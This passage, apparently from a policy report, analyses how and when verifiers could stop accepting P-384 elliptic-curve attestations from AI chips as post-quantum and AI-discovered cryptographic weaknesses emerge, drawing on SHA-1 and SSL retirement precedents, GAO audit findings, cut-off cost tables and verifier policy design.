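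Dates were also easier to keep when someone could refuse the old cryptography and did not have to pay for replacing it. Browser makers could reject SHA-1 certificates whatever the certificate authorities and their customers preferred. In the card industry, scanning companies tested merchants' systems from outside, and a system that still offered SSL could fail. Before June 2018, however, a merchant could answer a failed scan by documenting a plan to reduce the risk and migrate. The council also relaxed its own rule when merchants, banks and processors complained.

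A public demonstration of an attack seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for timely retirement. The card industry chose its first date after POODLE was public, and still postponed that date by two years. Chrome took three years to drop MD5 after researchers had used it to forge a certificate. Most browsers had acted against SHA-1 before anyone published a collision, although a new estimate of the attack's cost probably helped defeat Symantec's request for a delay. Nobody had publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA number when NIST's extended deadline arrived in 2013.

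There are too few cases to show why some dates were kept and others were not. Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, and only four of the retirements have reached their deadlines. Two of those four are not independent, because NIST postponed the deadlines for 1024-bit RSA and SHA-1 signatures in the same document. The cases also differed in the length of notice and the number of systems that had to change. They support only the weaker conclusion that a date for AI chips would face more pressure to postpone than the browsers' date did, because chips cost far more to replace than certificates.

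### How ready US agencies were

The best evidence on whether US agencies can meet the new dates comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), published on 6 October, examined 24 agencies, including the large cabinet departments. Auditors turned the White House budget office's guidance into three practices and compared each agency's inventories, funding estimates and planning documents against them. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) lists the three:

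- keeping an annual inventory of systems with vulnerable cryptography
- working out how much money the transition will need
- testing post-quantum cryptography within the agency

Only one of the 24 agencies had fully addressed any of the three, and it had fully addressed just one. Agencies also received credit for partial progress.

Most of the inventories did not identify all of the agency's high-impact systems and high-value assets, which have the earliest deadlines. Some left out details such as the operating system. Officials at one department told the auditors that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million physical and virtual devices. GAO blamed the gaps on a shortage of cryptography expertise and a lack of processes for building inventories and estimating costs. It also found that agencies lacked plans for testing.

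GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies in the original, non-public version of the report. Twelve agencies agreed, two partly agreed and seven took no position. One disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and FedScoop reports that the Interior Department did not respond.

The audit behind these findings ran from February 2024 to September 2025, and GAO then spent a year preparing a version it could publish. The audit ended nine months before the executive order, so it does not show how agencies responded to the new dates, and some may have improved a great deal since then. But most agencies still had incomplete inventories nearly three years after the budget office first asked for them in November 2022, which shows that a distant target had not produced much preparation.

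Weak leadership may have contributed. In an earlier review, GAO found that the national strategy lacked some milestones and had no performance measures for its goals, partly because no single organisation was responsible for coordinating it. The White House order now puts the budget director and the National Cyber Director jointly in charge.

GAO did not examine AI chips. But an agency that can't list its most important systems is unlikely to know which of its rented GPUs sign attestations with elliptic curves, or which software checks those attestations.

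### How much time is left

As of December 2026, agencies have about four years until the end of 2030, five until the end of 2031 and nine until the end of 2035. All three periods are shorter than the 10 to 20 years that past transitions took, according to NIST figures cited by Pogorelec.

The comparison is a little unfair, because agencies could start the work when NIST published its standards in 2024. Counting from then, they will have had just over 11 years by the end of 2035, which is within the range. For signatures in sensitive systems, they will have had a little over seven years, which is below it. But those are only some of the government's systems, and some of them will be much easier to change than others.

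Chip makers have less freedom than these totals suggest, because a chip's identity key is permanent. Much of the useful notice therefore comes before a chip is made, while designers can still choose the signature algorithm.

### What an announcement about chips should contain

The closest thing to an announcement so far is one sentence in a technical appendix to the budget office's memorandum. Vought writes that device attestation must move to post-quantum algorithms "to prevent device spoofing". He mentions the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, but not AI chips. The sentence makes it more likely that the 2031 signature deadline covers attestations from GPUs in sensitive systems. It does not require verifiers to reject the old attestations after that date, and does not apply to national security systems or private companies.

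A fuller announcement, from an organisation that runs a verifier, might read like this:

> From date A, newly made chips must not rely on RSA or elliptic curves alone to sign attestations. From date B, our verifier will reject any attestation that depends on those algorithms alone, at any key size and from a chip of any age. This includes signatures in the certificate chain. Manufacturers must offer post-quantum certificates by date A, and data centre operators must replace or upgrade older chips by date B. Older chips not upgraded by then will lose access to services that require attestation. Our security board may bring date B forward at 90 days' notice. It may postpone date B only after publishing its reasons and a risk assessment.

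This wording is an inference from the precedents, and no verifier has adopted anything like it. It includes both dates because date A alone would not stop forgeries. NIST's timetable has no equivalent of date A, so a manufacturer can comply with the timetable and still sell P-384 chips right up to its final deadline.

The algorithms and key sizes need to be spelled out because NIST changed the status of P-384 between its draft and final reports, and readers of the draft disagreed about hybrids. The word "alone" in the example permits hybrids. Vought also covers unlisted algorithms by encouraging agencies to treat any public-key algorithm as vulnerable unless they definitely know that it resists quantum computers.

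Naming who must act would avoid the problem that GAO found in the national strategy. Vought's memorandum is a model here too, because it makes the chief information officer and the chief security officer accountable for accepting risks and requires the owner of each system to make the change. For AI chips, the manufacturer, the data centre operator and the verifier would each need their own instructions, because none of them can complete the migration without the others.

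The consequence of missing the date should be specific and, ideally, automatic. A browser can reject a certificate without an inspector or court. The executive order is weaker because it depends on Congress providing the money and gives nobody a right to sue an agency that falls behind. It may be more effective with suppliers, since it calls for a rule to be proposed by 19 December 2026 that would require certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

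Finally, people need to know who can change the date and on what grounds. The card industry's council showed that an organisation can postpone its own deadline after hearing from the companies it regulates. NIST has now shown that new research can make a timetable too slow within weeks of publication. An announcement should therefore make it quick to bring the date forward and harder to postpone it. It would also help to ask what burden a date would impose before fixing it. In their 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky asked reviewers whether retiring a group of shorter hash functions at the end of 2030 would place an unacceptable burden on anyone. The card industry's council received its most influential feedback only after publishing a deadline, which it then had to withdraw.

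## How could a date for AI chip attestations be chosen?

A verifier that sets a date for rejecting old attestations has to weigh the harm of rejecting genuine chips that still work, if the date is too early, against the harm of accepting forgeries, if it is too late. The first harm is fairly easy to calculate. If GPUs serve for six years, a cut-off at the end of 2031 would shorten the useful life of every P-384 chip made from 2026 onwards, while a cut-off at the end of 2035 would not affect those made before 2030.

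The second harm is much harder to estimate because nobody knows when forgery will become possible, and whoever manages it first may keep quiet. Forgery also may not require a quantum computer. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. These uncertainties favour a fixed date that chip buyers can plan around, with a power to bring it forward at short notice.

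### From Mosca's theorem to a manufacturing date

Under Mosca's theorem, the formula in NIST's 2024 draft, protection will fail too soon if X (how long it must last) plus Y (how long migration takes) is greater than Z (the time until an attack). X is close to zero for a live attestation, so the migration only has to finish before the attack.

X is much longer for an archived attestation, but timestamping can shorten it. Suppose an inspector has a timestamping service use ML-DSA to sign a hash of each report on the day it arrives. Someone who learns to forge P-384 signatures in 2034 could still write a false report, but could not give it a timestamp from 2027. The service has to sign before forgery becomes possible, because a later timestamp would show only that the report existed by a date when it could already have been forged.

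Migration is the difficult part for chips. It ends when verifiers stop accepting the old keys, which may be years after the manufacturer starts selling post-quantum chips. Let M be the date when the last old-key chip leaves the factory, and let s be the number of years a chip serves (not the s in an ECDSA signature). A verifier can accept every genuine chip for its full service life and still keep out forgers only if M + s comes before the first attack. If the last P-384 GPU ships at the end of 2028 and serves for six years, the verifier has to accept its key until the end of 2034, and its signature must remain unforgeable until then.

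A manufacturer can use the same sum to work backwards from a cut-off date. If verifiers will stop accepting old keys on date D, a chip that stays in service for s years must be made by D − s to avoid being cut off while in use. With s = 6, a cut-off at the end of 2031, when sensitive federal systems must switch to post-quantum signatures, gives a last manufacturing date at the end of 2025, which has already passed. NIST's general date of 2035 gives the end of 2029. The six years are an assumption, and each extra year of service makes both manufacturing dates a year earlier.

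### How much service a date would cost

Suppose manufacturers ship P-384 chips at an even rate from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028, then switch to post-quantum keys. If chips are used for six years, the average chip ships in mid-2027 and retires in mid-2033. A cut-off at the end of 2031 would shorten its service life by 1.5 years, or 25%. The loss would range from almost nothing for the earliest chips to three years for the latest. With a cut-off at the end of 2035, no chip would lose any service life.

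The table repeats the calculation for other service lives.

| Years of service | Last chip spared by a 2031 cut-off | Average loss | Last chip spared by a 2035 cut-off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | End of 2027 | 0.2 years (4%) | End of 2031 | None |
| 5 | End of 2026 | 0.7 years (13%) | End of 2030 | None |
| 6 | End of 2025 | 1.5 years (25%) | End of 2029 | None |
| 8 | End of 2023 | 3.5 years (44%) | End of 2027 | 0.2 years (2%) |
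| 10 | End of 2021 | 5.5 years (55%) | End of 2025 | 1.5 years (15%) |

Once a date is early enough to affect every chip, each chip loses another year of attestation for every year the date is moved earlier. The average loss is larger when sales are growing, because more of the chips are young when the date arrives. If shipments doubled each year instead of staying level, the average loss under the 2031 date would rise from 1.5 years to about 1.9. A chip can still do calculations after verifiers stop trusting its signature.

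In the six-year example, the 2035 date has a different flaw. The last P-384 chip is due to retire at the end of 2034, but verifiers would keep accepting P-384 attestations throughout 2035. Any that arrived that year would come from either a forger or an owner who had kept a chip longer than expected. A verifier with records of its chips' ages could stop accepting P-384 attestations a year earlier with almost no downside.

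### Rejecting genuine chips or accepting forged ones

A simple calculation can help in choosing the date. Let G be the yearly value of the services that depend on genuine attestations from old chips. Let F be the damage that forged attestations would do in a year, and let p be the chance that someone can forge them that year and does. Accepting the old keys for another year is worthwhile while G is greater than the expected damage, p × F, so the verifier should stop when p rises above G/F. If F is 20 times G, that threshold is 5%.

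The factor of 20 is invented, but the calculation shows how the threshold changes over time. G falls as old chips retire, but F need not fall, because a forger can impersonate any chip that the verifier still accepts. In the six-year example, a third of the chips have retired by the start of 2033, which lowers the threshold to 3.3%. It falls to 1.7% a year later and to zero by 2035. Even if the danger never grew, the remaining chips would eventually no longer be worth the risk.

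The threshold also depends on what the attestation is for. A customer who rents a GPU for moderately sensitive work may lose more from a sudden cut-off than from a small chance of forgery. An export inspector who accepts a forged location report could miss an entire smuggled cluster. The inspector should therefore stop accepting P-384 earlier than the customer, perhaps by several years, even if they use the same verification service.

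An attacker may also find it cheaper to extract a key from the hardware than to break the cryptography. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that many Trusted Platform Modules more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048. He guesses that physically extracting a key from one costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. He would probably still prefer a weak key in hardware to a strong key on a disk as long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, but he says he has no idea what breaking it costs.

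The same reasoning applies to a single GPU, but not to the keys further up the certificate chain. Opening a GPU would not reveal NVIDIA's root key, and an attacker could justify spending far more to calculate that key than one chip's key. The verifier should judge the risk by the most valuable elliptic-curve key in the chain, and could set an earlier date for the manufacturer's keys than for those in individual chips.

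### How large a quantum computer is needed

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits, the basic units of hardware, into one reliable logical qubit. Researchers estimate the computing resources an attack would need by counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that take up much of the running time.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026) gives two designs for breaking secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Both need about a tenth of the resources of the best earlier design, by a measure that combines machine size and running time. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, given one error per thousand operations. According to *Brief introduction to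 post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the attack would take minutes. P-256 has the same key length as secp256k1, so breaking it should take similar resources.

Searches in December 2026 found no equally recent estimate for P-384, the curve that NVIDIA documents. If the number of qubits grows in proportion to the key length and the number of gates grows with its cube, P-384 would need roughly 1,800 logical qubits and 300 million gates. That is 1.5 times as many qubits and 3.4 times as many gates as the smaller design for a 256-bit curve, which would probably not delay an attacker for long. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, recalls that when he founded Google's certificate authority, the consensus was that a quantum computer would break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time, so engineers chose P-256 because it was faster.

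Current quantum computers have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, so an attacker would need around a hundred times as many or more. But estimates of the number required are falling, particularly fast for elliptic curves. The remaining doubts are mostly about engineering. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the attack on P-256, with a computer-checkable proof that covers its chance of success and the resources it uses.

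To get a year from any of this, a forecaster has to guess how quickly engineers will build larger machines and how much further the requirement will fall. The official deadlines are not forecasts, since they also reflect how fast governments think they can migrate. A more honest approach is to give the verifier a probability for each year in a range and compare the running total with the threshold G/F. If that threshold is 5%, the verifier has to act long before an attack becomes likely.

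### Why the first forger may keep quiet

A government that could forge attestations would have reason to keep that secret, because verifiers would stop accepting the old signatures if they found out. It would do better to forge them rarely, against valuable targets, to avoid creating a noticeable pattern. The lack of a public demonstration is therefore weak evidence that nobody can forge attestations.

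Researchers who do publish have also become more secretive. The team behind the March estimate withheld its circuits, the detailed instructions that a quantum computer would follow, and instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that circuits needing the stated computing resources exist without revealing them. This delayed others by about three months. In June, an independent group openly published a design that needs similar resources for adding points on the curve, the step that the attack repeats.

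There is also a dispute about whether the NSA has kept such a secret for a decade. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency knew of an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Wang points out that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 and then required 192 bits of strength from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. In the same year, it advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to save their money and wait for post-quantum algorithms.

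The NSA's stated reason at the time was progress in quantum computing. Wang finds this unconvincing because quantum computers threaten RSA as well. The theory fits the facts, but the NSA may also have simply wanted a wider safety margin for one family of algorithms. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. Eleven years of public scrutiny have not settled the question, which is a good reason not to make a date for AI chip attestations depend on proof that somebody can forge them.

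### Weaknesses found with AI

Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on 5 December 2026. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

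Neither the statement nor the US government names an algorithm, so outsiders have tried to identify it from the advice the NSA issued on 2 December. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are much weaker than people thought. Schneier (2026) gives this some support in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, where he says a reliable source told him that P-256 was broken. He adds that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system.

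Others are more cautious. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same advice even if there were no new attack. He later wrote that Chrome's response supported Valsorda's view. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). That would include NVIDIA's P-384 keys, although Prince may only have been recommending caution.

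The most specific claim is a rumour, reported by Cook (2026) in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, that a new algorithm cuts the strength of an elliptic-curve key from half its length in bits to a third. A 256-bit key would then have about 85 bits of strength instead of 128. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack would cost roughly $100 million, though other rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. If the rumour is true, P-384 would fall from 192 bits to 128. Attacking it would still cost trillions of times as much as attacking a 256-bit key, so P-384 attestations would be safe for now. A verifier should not rely on this, because nobody has published the algorithm and later versions might be faster.

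The danger to chips would also depend on what the attacker needs besides a public key. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) raises this question about P-256 and offers three possibilities, which would have quite different consequences for attestation:

- **Many signatures from one device.** An H100's identity key signs a new certificate only after a full reset, so an attacker might struggle to collect enough.
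- **A huge table that the attacker calculates once.** The same table might then work for every key on the curve. After paying for it, the attacker could forge attestations from one chip after another at little extra cost.
- **Nothing else.** Every chip with a public certificate would be exposed, just as it would be to a quantum computer.

Whichever of these is right, Z in Mosca's theorem must now be the time until any attack on the old signature becomes possible, not only one that needs a large quantum computer. Outsiders can follow at least some of the progress in quantum hardware, and a hundredfold increase in qubits is hard to achieve quickly. But a mathematical discovery could come at any time, and the resulting attack might run on existing computers. Schneier expects open-source models to reach the labs' level in cryptography within months, so keeping the current findings secret may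 not give defenders much extra time.

The post-quantum algorithms face some risk from AI too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that researchers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Neither NIST nor the NSA tells agencies to use HAWK, and the attack affected no production systems. But Schneier was surprised that the NSA wanted people to hurry towards newer algorithms that cryptographers have studied less. His concern is another reason to prefer hybrid signatures for chips. The rules for retiring a signature should also apply to any algorithm, so that verifiers could retire ML-DSA if they ever had to.

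### A power to bring the date forward

Google responded to the NSA's warning within about a day. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Certificate authorities and site owners got 102 days' notice, about a quarter of the shortest notice given for the earlier retirements. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla also plans to move away from P-256 but has given no date.

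Google acted without proof that anybody could forge a certificate. Its announcement refers to "increased urgency" but gives no technical reason. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that neither browser maker's plan suggested that the company believed a practical attack on P-256 exists today. The decision was still a large burden for Google. Hurst found that about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on a P-256 authority, and that Google's own certificate authority accounts for roughly two-thirds of them.

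The short notice is workable because website certificates don't last long, and nearly all of the affected ones will expire before March anyway. The authorities still have to hurry, because D − s for a 90-day certificate is 15 December 2026. Garrett gives almost the same date, warning on 4 December that authorities had until the end of the following week to switch. For a GPU that serves for six years, D − s would be March 2021, before NVIDIA had released the H100.

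An emergency cut-off for chips would therefore do much more damage. If verifiers brought the date forward to the middle of 2029 in the earlier example, the average P-384 chip would lose four of its six years. This is a serious objection to giving anyone the power to impose such a cut-off, especially if the alarm might be false. But without that power, verifiers that learned of an attack in 2029 would have to accept forgeries until 2031 or 2035, or improvise a cut-off.

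The power would work better if it were temporary and applied in stages. After a credible warning, verifiers could immediately stop relying on the affected signatures for export inspections and other uses where a forgery would do great harm. Inspectors could visit in person or use some other check in the meantime. Commercial customers could have 90 days, close to what Chrome gave, to move their secrets to other chips. The suspension could then lapse after another 90 days unless someone renewed it. With that limit, those customers would lose about three months of attestation in a false alarm, instead of several years.

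The standard of evidence matters as much as the length of notice. A rule that required a published attack would not protect against a government that kept its own successful attack secret. It also would not have covered the findings of December 2026, which the companies and the US government have chosen not to describe. Under the earlier calculation, a verifier whose threshold is 5% should act on a warning that it thinks has a 10% chance of being right. A verifier with less at stake could reasonably wait for more evidence.

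If secret evidence is enough to suspend trust, a government or a competitor could invent a threat to disable chips it disliked. One protection would be to suspend a signature algorithm for every manufacturer's chips at once, so that nobody could single out a rival. Another would be to require independent cryptographers to examine the evidence in confidence before anyone renews the suspension. This review may be hard to arrange. Soghoian describes a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. Under such rules, an independent verifier might learn of the next weakness long after the government does.

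## Who can make an old attestation stop counting?

An end date takes effect only when somebody refuses the old signature. Browsers refused SHA-1 certificates, scanning companies could fail merchants whose systems still offered SSL, and from 2028 the NSA's evaluators will reject new products without post-quantum algorithms. If nobody refuses, a P-384 attestation still verifies after the deadline, because the equation the verifier checks doesn't involve the date.

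NVIDIA has the most power to refuse old attestations from its chips, since other verification services depend on its own. Customers, export officials and inspectors could also refuse them in the decisions they control. Searches in December 2026 found no date set by any of these parties for doing so. Congress was then about to add the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill. The act would require checks on the location of exported chips, but the provisions reported so far do not cover which signatures those checks may rely on.

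The browsers' approach worked partly because website owners wanted visitors to trust their sites. Someone who has moved a chip in violation of export rules may prefer an attestation that can be forged, as long as officials still accept it. Rejecting an old attestation therefore has to leave the chip's owner worse off.

### Two policies

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a general description of attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). Nobody is obliged to follow it, but it distinguishes two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is the appraisal of evidence, in which a verifier checks the chip's signed report, along with the manufacturer's certificates and reference values, against a set of rules called an appraisal policy. The verifier's owner chooses the rules, and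 the outcome is called an attestation result.

The second decision is what to do with the result. The relying party, which is the person or service that will release a secret or grant access, makes this decision using its own appraisal policy. If a hospital rents a GPU, the verifier might be NVIDIA's service and the relying party might be the hospital's own key server. The hospital could decide to release its key only if the result is a pass and debugging is off.

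Either the verifier or the relying party can set an end date in its policy. A date in the verifier's policy affects everyone who uses that verifier. A relying party can be stricter than its verifier, but it can also ignore a failed result or use another verifier, so one verifier's refusal does not end trust everywhere. A browser fills both roles, which helps explain why a few browser makers could end trust in SHA-1 certificates for most of the web.

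A relying party can apply its rules only to the facts it receives. The results NVIDIA lists show whether a chip's certificates are valid, expired, invalid or revoked, but not which algorithm was used to sign them. A hospital that receives only these results can't write a rule that rejects P-384 signatures after 2031. It could reject older GPU models by name, but someone who forges a report may also be able to choose the model it names. Adding the algorithm to the results would be a small change for NVIDIA and would let each customer set its own cutoff date.

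### Who is in a position to refuse

NVIDIA's verification service affects more than its direct users. When a customer asks Intel to attest a processor and a GPU together, Intel checks the processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result at all. Intel also offers a local verifier that doesn't send the evidence to NVIDIA, but it still gets its reference values and revocation information from there. If NVIDIA began to reject P-384, Intel's normal route would reject it the same day. The local verifier would keep accepting it until somebody changed its rules or NVIDIA stopped supplying the reference values.

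The same service supports Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that data centre operators use to monitor their GPUs. An agent on each server collects evidence from the GPU, NVIDIA checks that evidence daily or on demand, and the operator sees a pass or a fail. The tool monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only on the last two.

A cloud customer can also run its own verifier and reject P-384 whenever it likes. That protects only its own secrets, but a bank can keep its own model safe even if other banks still accept old attestations. For confidential computing, customers could therefore stop accepting P-384 at different times without much harm to one another.

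Export officials have a different kind of power because they can restrict chip sales. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales got 90 days to get licences. The rule concerns buyers and destinations, and Johnson's account does not mention signatures. But a licensing office could in principle make post-quantum attestation a condition of new licences, or refuse more chips to an operator whose existing ones no longer pass. It would have less influence over an operator that doesn't want more chips.

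An inspectorate that checked compliance with an agreement on AI would probably be both verifier and relying party, as a browser is. Its refusal to accept an old attestation would matter only if the agreement specified a consequence, such as a visit to the data centre.

### A rule against the algorithm

The most precise way to enforce a date is a rule in the verifier's policy. Once the date has passed, the verifier would take these steps for each attestation:

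1. Read the time from a clock that the verifier trusts. The dates in the report and certificates are no use here, because a forger can write any date.
2. List every signature that the decision depends on, with its algorithm.
3. Reject the attestation if any of these signatures relies on RSA or elliptic curves alone.
4. Check the signatures, nonce and measurements as before.
5. Give the reason for any rejection, so that the chip's owner can distinguish a retired algorithm from tampering.

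The list in step 2 is longer than it might seem. If the following signatures all used elliptic curves, each would give a forger a different point of attack.

| Signature | Who makes it | What a forger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | The chip | Invent measurements for that chip |
| Certificates | The manufacturer and the chip | Invent chips that don't exist |
| Reference values | The manufacturer | Make tampered firmware look approved |
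| Reply about revocation | The manufacturer | Make a revoked certificate look good |
| Attestation result | The verifier | Invent a pass without any chip |

A verifier that rejected P-384 reports but signed its own results with P-384 would still leave its customers exposed. The last three signatures come from ordinary servers, whose owners can change the algorithm without replacing any GPUs and could do so years before the date for chips.

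The owner of any verifier can adopt a rule like this without waiting for NVIDIA, and can bring the date forward by editing one line. The rule doesn't affect chips with newer signatures. But it works only in verifiers whose owners install it.

### Expiry, revocation and removing the root

A separate rule may be needed even though certificates already contain an expiry date. In the sample result that Intel publishes for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificate chains expire on 31 December 9999, the date used for certificates with no planned end. If real chips follow the sample, their certificates will not expire in time to help. The certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in October and December 2027, so NVIDIA will have to renew those anyway and could change their algorithm then.

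NVIDIA could put a real expiry date in the certificates of future chips. Verifiers that check expiry would then reject those certificates after that date without a new rule. However, NVIDIA would have to choose the date at manufacture, when it knows least about future attacks. Issuing shorter-lived certificates to existing chips would not help by itself, because a forger could present the old certificate instead. A forger who had recovered a manufacturer's key could also issue a certificate with any expiry date.

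NVIDIA can withdraw a certificate it has issued by revoking it. It could revoke one chip's certificate, or an intermediate certificate on which thousands of chips depend. It can apparently also put a certificate on hold, since its verifier has a warning for that case. In the standard certificate format, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can later lift, so it would suit an alarm that might prove false.

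Only the issuer can revoke a certificate, and it can't revoke one it doesn't know about. A forger with an intermediate key could create certificates that never passed through NVIDIA's systems. A careful verifier would reject any certificate whose status was unknown, but even that may not be enough. The standard protocol for checking status allows the answer "good" for a certificate that nobody issued, and a forger could also copy the serial number of a genuine certificate.

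Removing the old root is more drastic. Each verifier keeps its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and if the verifier's owner deletes that copy, every certificate chain that ends at that root fails. This blocks forged certificates for invented chips as well as for real ones, whatever dates and serial numbers the forgeries carry. It also cuts off any post-quantum chips that NVIDIA has certified under the same root, so NVIDIA would first have to create a new root and move those chips to it.

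The old root has to be removed from every verifier that holds a copy, and an owner who wants to keep trusting it can download it again from the public web address where NVIDIA supplies its attestation certificates. Similarly, certificate authorities kept signing with SHA-1 for old devices under roots that modern browsers had dropped.

A sensible order would be to reject the algorithm on the announced date and remove the root soon afterwards, in case the rejection rule contains a mistake. Revocation is more useful before the date, when a verifier needs to reject particular chips but accept the rest.

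### A new key under an old root

Suppose NVIDIA builds a chip with an ML-DSA identity key but certifies it under an elliptic-curve root. Although the chip's own signature would resist a quantum computer, a forger with one could calculate the root's private key from its public key. The forger could then create a new ML-DSA key and sign a certificate identifying it as an NVIDIA chip's key. Signatures made with the forger's key would pass the verifier's check.

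The new key has some value because a forger must now recover one of the manufacturer's keys instead of the chip's own. But an attacker who can break P-384 would probably start with the manufacturer's keys anyway.

It would also not be enough for NVIDIA to create a post-quantum root and use it to certify the P-384 keys of chips already in service. Forgers could not invent chips, because they could not sign new certificates, but they could still calculate the private key of any real chip whose certificate they had and impersonate that chip. The whole chain, from the root to the chip's report, has to be post-quantum.

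The SHA-1 ban could safely exempt root certificates because browsers kept their own copies. But a stored copy doesn't protect an elliptic-curve root, because it contains the public key a forger would use to derive the private key.

A verifier could avoid relying on the old root by keeping a list of genuine chips' ML-DSA keys, obtained from NVIDIA through another secure channel. This is practical for a company with a few hundred GPUs, but less so for a service that checks chips from all over the world.

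### Chips with two signatures

A manufacturer that wants its chips to work with old and new verifiers may include both a P-384 key and an ML-DSA key. Whether this makes the chip safer depends on the verifier's rule. The table assumes that the ML-DSA key has a fully post-quantum certificate chain.

| Verifier's rule | Older chip with P-384 only | Chip with both keys | Forger who has calculated a P-384 key |
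|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either signature | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Require both from newer chips and P-384 from older ones | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted when posing as an older chip |
| Require ML-DSA from every chip | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Under the first rule, the second key adds no security because a forger can pass by sending only a P-384 signature. The POODLE attack similarly got around TLS by forcing browsers back to SSL.

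To apply the second rule during a transition, the verifier has to know which chips are newer. NVIDIA could mark a two-key chip's P-384 certificate as not acceptable on its own. This would stop a forger who had only that chip's P-384 key, because the certificate would show that the chip has two keys. But a forger with one of the manufacturer's elliptic-curve keys could issue a certificate without the mark.

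Only the third rule stops the forger, and it also rejects every old chip. A verifier that adopts it can keep checking the P-384 signature in case somebody finds a flaw in ML-DSA. The chip can't enforce these checks, because software on the server could drop one of the signatures before the verifier sees it.

### Archived attestations

Old records could still be useful after live attestations stop being accepted. An inspector in 2036 could rely on a report from 2027 if a timestamping service had signed a hash of it with a post-quantum algorithm before anyone could forge such a report.

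The service needs only the hash, so the report stays private. To cover many reports, the service can arrange their hashes in pairs, hash each pair, repeat until one value is left, and sign only that value. To prove that one report was in a batch of a million, the inspector needs 20 further hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte with SHA-384. If the service also prints the final value in a newspaper or posts it in several public logs, it can't later insert a report into an old batch without someone noticing.

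The hash should cover everything the verifier based its decision on: the report, the nonce and a record of who issued it, the certificate chain, the revocation response, and the reference values in force that day. Otherwise, the inspector in 2036 could show that the report was old but might not be able to show that it had passed.

After the end date, a verifier could still accept an archived report timestamped before that date and label the result as historical. But if the end date is in 2031 and somebody secretly learns to forge reports in 2030, a report first timestamped in 2031 is doubtful even if its timestamp precedes the end date. Inspectors should therefore timestamp their existing archives now, given the December 2026 warnings about weaknesses in current cryptography.

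### Why an owner might want to keep the old signature

When browsers began to reject SHA-1, website owners who did nothing lost visitors. Similarly, customers of a cloud company that rents out confidential GPUs will take their secrets to a provider with newer chips if their verifiers reject P-384. The browser precedent should apply fairly well to this market, even though replacing chips costs more than replacing certificates.

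Export checks and inspections create different incentives because the chip's owner is the one under suspicion. An honest owner has to pay for new hardware just to give the same answer as before. A dishonest owner will want a later deadline because they benefit for as long as the old signature counts. Both will complain of cost, disruption and short notice, so the verifier can't tell from the complaints who is honest.

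RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine learning model and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, who may include the customers who bought the devices. Web browsers rarely faced this problem when retiring SHA-1, since most site owners wanted the same thing as their visitors.

A chip whose attestation is rejected still computes as fast as before. If officials treat a missing attestation as no information, a dishonest owner loses nothing by failing. The rejection has to lead to something the owner wants to avoid, such as an early inspection or the loss of future supplies.

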